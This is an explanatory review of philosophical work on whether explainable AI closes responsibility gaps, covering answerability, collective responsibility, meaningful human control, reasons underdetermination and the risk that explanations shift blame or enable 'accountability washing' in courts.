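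With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener considers both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, since a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but does not remove it. The same reasoning applies to testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants.

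This creates a different problem, because society cannot hold all these people answerable in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. The volunteer would thereby permit others to hold her answerable, so they would not be treating her unjustly.

If Kiener is right, the judge who relies on a risk score is answerable for an unjust sentence even if she could not have understood the tool. She would owe an answer even without an explanation, though an explanation might help her give a better answer, which is why Coeckelbergh wants one.

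The obvious objection is that there may still be nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent. The movement of planets, for example, leaves no gap because nobody needs to be responsible for it. He doubts that a society with fair practices of answering would also need blame, except where the answers revealed that someone was at fault. Since careless engineers could still be blamed, his proposal would preserve much of the incentive to be careful. It does less for April, the rejected applicant in Baum and colleagues' example, if she is owed someone to resent.

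In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Taylor examines another way of closing the gap without explanations. He asks whether a group can be responsible for an outcome when no individual is. Coeckelbergh notes that "collective responsibility" can mean either that many individuals each bear responsibility or that an organisation or community bears it as an agent in its own right, which is far more controversial. Taylor concludes that existing philosophical models of collective responsibility rarely help, because either they do not apply to the case or the responsibility they establish would not remove the problems that people associate with a gap.

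Both difficulties could arise in medicine. A hospital has procedures for making decisions and might count as an agent, but the hospital, a software vendor and a supplier of training data may have no common plan or procedure. Even if the hospital is responsible, that may give an individual doctor little reason to take more care.

Wood (2024) replied to Taylor's paper on collective responsibility, not to the one on XAI. He accepts that Taylor raises interesting philosophical issues but thinks the discussion needs to account for how war and military institutions work. He argues that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, at least one person will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows. Taylor (2024) answered him in *Responsibility for What?*, a three-page reply in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*.

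The main difficulty for Wood's position is that being responsible for a decision may not make someone responsible for everything that follows from it. If a commander sends out a well-tested drone and it destroys an ambulance because of an unforeseeable error, she is clearly responsible for sending the drone. It is less clear that she is to blame for destroying the ambulance, any more than John is to blame for Mary's broken arm if he had every reason to think he was pressing a light switch. But if she knew that the drone misidentified one vehicle in a thousand, she accepted that risk, and Wood's conclusion looks much stronger. It is also stronger for armies than for courts, because an army has a chain of command, while the agency that buys a risk tool and the judge who uses it may each expect the other to check it.

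Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control of autonomous systems, and responsibility for them, by using them to extend the human will rather than replace it. He opposes accounts of human control that would rule out ever deploying a system fully autonomously.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) also denies that AI creates a distinctive responsibility gap. It argues that the gap is either the problem of many hands or the question of whether collectives can be responsible, both of which are older than AI. This argument fits the case of Carol and Dan better than that of Herbert, the human resources manager in Baum and colleagues' example. Herbert makes the final decision alone, and his excuse that he did not know the software was biased would be just as good if a single programmer had written the software.

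### Whether responsibility depends on explanation

Someone can accept that AI creates problems for responsibility and still doubt that explanations solve them. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the epistemic and control conditions "a red herring". They argue that evidence from cognitive science shows people have very similar difficulties knowing and controlling their own actions, though AI can make these difficulties worse. An experienced doctor may be unable to say what made her suspect a rare disease, yet patients hold her responsible for the diagnosis. If she is responsible despite this, opacity alone cannot explain why responsibility fails when she uses software.

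Baum and colleagues could reply that the epistemic condition requires Herbert to be in a position to know that he is discriminating, and he could know this about his own decision without knowing how his neurons produced it. This reply works less well for unconscious bias, because Herbert might then know as little about the reasons for his own decision as about the reasons for the software's output.

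Santoni de Sio (2024, quoted in Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*) calls explainability "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps. He helped develop the theory of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Tracing requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The "system" includes the people, laws and institutions around the software.

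Kozlovski illustrates tracing with the 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber car with a human test driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Naming the test driver as the responsible person would not be enough to satisfy the condition. She would also need suitable training and a car in which she could feasibly intervene. Explainability is not sufficient, because even a perfect explanation of the car's behaviour would not help a driver who has half a second to brake. It may not be necessary either, because the theory is deliberately unspecific about what counts as understanding a system. In some settings, knowing how the system usually behaves could be enough.

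This goes further than Taylor's conclusion, which concerns the limits of existing techniques. Better techniques might overcome those limits, but they would not give the test driver more time.

Kozlovski gives explanation a larger role. He thinks that access to a system's reasons will often be an effective way to achieve tracing, especially where software advises a person, though he does not want to reduce tracing to explainability. He supports this with Herbert's case. Baum and colleagues excuse Herbert from blame, and Kozlovski adds that the rejection does not reflect Herbert's values. He also argues that Herbert is not answerable for the discrimination, because Herbert only passes on the software's recommendation and cannot say why it was discriminatory.

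Kiener's two conditions seem to give the opposite result, that Herbert is answerable, because he contributed to the discrimination and a recruiter has an obligation to guard against it. The disagreement is about what an answer has to contain. For Kozlovski, Herbert must be able to give the reasons behind the rejection, which requires an explanation of the software. Kiener would be satisfied without one if Herbert acknowledged his part in the rejection and explained what precautions he had taken.

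Kozlovski's main concern is that reasons sometimes do not settle a choice, which would remain a problem even if Herbert knew all the relevant reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers in law and as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should decide the matter, and it often doesn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that it threatens both tracking and tracing. He leaves possible solutions to future research.

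Suppose April has more experience than another applicant, Abigail, but Abigail speaks more languages, and the reasons do not settle which to hire. The software still has to rank them, so it gives Abigail 81 points and April 79. An accurate explanation could account for the two-point difference, but other weights that would have put April first might have been just as reasonable. Herbert could then understand exactly how the software reached its ranking without having any better reason to follow it.

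This also challenges Baum and colleagues' argument that Herbert is not directly responsible when his choice between his own judgement and the software's is arbitrary. The person who chooses law over the clarinet is responsible for that choice even though reasons did not settle it. Baum and colleagues could answer that she knows what each career offers, while Herbert does not know what he would be endorsing if he followed an unexplained recommendation. If this is right, his ignorance excuses him, and the arbitrariness of his choice is only a result of that ignorance.

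Babic and colleagues think that post hoc methods cannot supply a system's motivating reasons, so they would stop looking for them. They argue that an effective justification needs only normative reasons for using the model or accepting its output, and that these are available. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

A model's justifiability does not guarantee that anyone would be responsible for its mistakes. Part of Herbert's excuse for the discrimination is that he had good reason to trust the accredited software, and a stronger justification might strengthen that excuse. It might also make it easier to hold the executive who adopted the software answerable, because she would have to defend her criteria for choosing it. So justifiability may shift responsibility from the person who uses a system to the person who chose it.

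Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks XAI can help to justify outputs. He was responding to Koskinen, who denies both that XAI can provide public justificatory reasons for what opaque systems produce and that developers can be epistemically responsible for how those systems process information. Peters defends both claims. He points out that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done without AI, because any inference from past cases to new ones can go wrong. If he is right, the contrast between explaining and justifying is less sharp than Babic and colleagues suggest. But his subject is trust in science, where other researchers can often check a result by repeating the study, and a court cannot check a prison sentence that way.

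In *When is explainable AI useful?*, Robbins begins the case against explanations with outputs that people can check in another way. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, the doctor will order a biopsy. The biopsy gives her all the control an explanation was supposed to give, and she learns more from it than from a note about the mole's edges. This works well for moles the software flags. But a mole it classifies as harmless may never get a biopsy, and then a strange explanation could be the only warning that something is wrong.

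No such test exists for an output like "best candidate". Even if the person hired does well, someone better may have applied. Here, Robbins argues, people need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice, and post hoc methods cannot reliably reveal them. Using XAI is like asking an outside committee to guess, from the applications and the result alone, why a hiring committee chose someone. But an outside committee that compared hundreds of decisions might notice that women rarely got the job. The analogy is therefore a stronger objection to relying on an explanation of a single decision than to studying a system's behaviour as a whole.

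### Whether explanations can make matters worse

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima and colleagues worry that explanations may draw blame towards software. They start from T. M. Scanlon's account, on which blaming someone is partly a response to the reasons behind what they did. Software that appears to give reasons may then seem an appropriate thing to blame. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. People blame AI systems even without explanations, so the paper claims only that explainability may add to the blame, partly by making the software seem more intentional.

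The people a system makes decisions about may also get undeserved blame. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed 5,000 euros less. She pays off that amount, applies again, and is rejected by a model that the bank has since retrained. Because the explanation suggested that she could control the outcome, the second rejection may look like her own fault. Lima and colleagues argue that explanations often give people a false sense of understanding and control, and that companies could exploit this to scapegoat those people or the algorithm. They recommend binding regulation, as well as interpretable models, which they think would keep attention on the developers' responsibilities.

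A company cannot make an applicant morally responsible by blaming her. But if everyone blamed her anyway, an explanation that closed the responsibility gap in principle would do little to improve developers' incentives or help victims. If many people are responsible, as Kiener argues, scapegoating becomes easier, because a company can blame whichever of them is most convenient.

Even experts can find explanations confusing. Robbins describes a 2024 experiment in which Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa gave classification tasks to people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning. The participants who received SHAP explanations found them confusing and did no better than those who received none.

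*Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a researcher's account of a case study published in *AI & Society*, is about pressure on the person who receives the explanation. The study concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. A judge who follows a high score can defend her decision as scientific. She is free to depart from the score, but then she has to justify herself and may be blamed if the defendant reoffends.

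An explanation can add to this pressure by giving the judge a convenient reason for the score, such as "prior arrests". She can repeat it in her ruling without knowing whether the tool used the arrests sensibly or whether they reflect heavier policing of the defendant's neighbourhood. The study's author calls this "accountability washing", because the explanation makes the decision easier to defend without making it better understood. Explanations written by a language model could make this worse, because they may be persuasive without accurately describing how the system produced the score. For high-stakes decisions, the author recommends interpretable models and procedures that let defendants contest the score and judges disagree with it.

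The case study develops a concept and proposes a mechanism, but it does not measure how often explanations make judges defer to COMPAS. It gives courts a reason to look for this effect but is weaker evidence that the effect is common. The pressure it describes also does not necessarily remove the judge's responsibility. If she suspects a score is wrong and follows it to protect her career, the pressure may reduce her blame, but she cannot plead ignorance.

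### Replies and citations

Wood published a reply to Taylor's paper on collective responsibility, but no one seems to have published a sustained reply to *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?*.

Kiener, Kozlovski and Robbins all published on closely related questions after Taylor's paper appeared online, but none of them cites it, so their similar arguments are not evidence of its influence. Robbins's conclusion is closest to Taylor's, but he reaches it by asking which outputs people can check. Baum and colleagues and Lima and colleagues already disagreed in 2022, two years before Taylor's paper appeared, over whether explanations help people assign responsibility.
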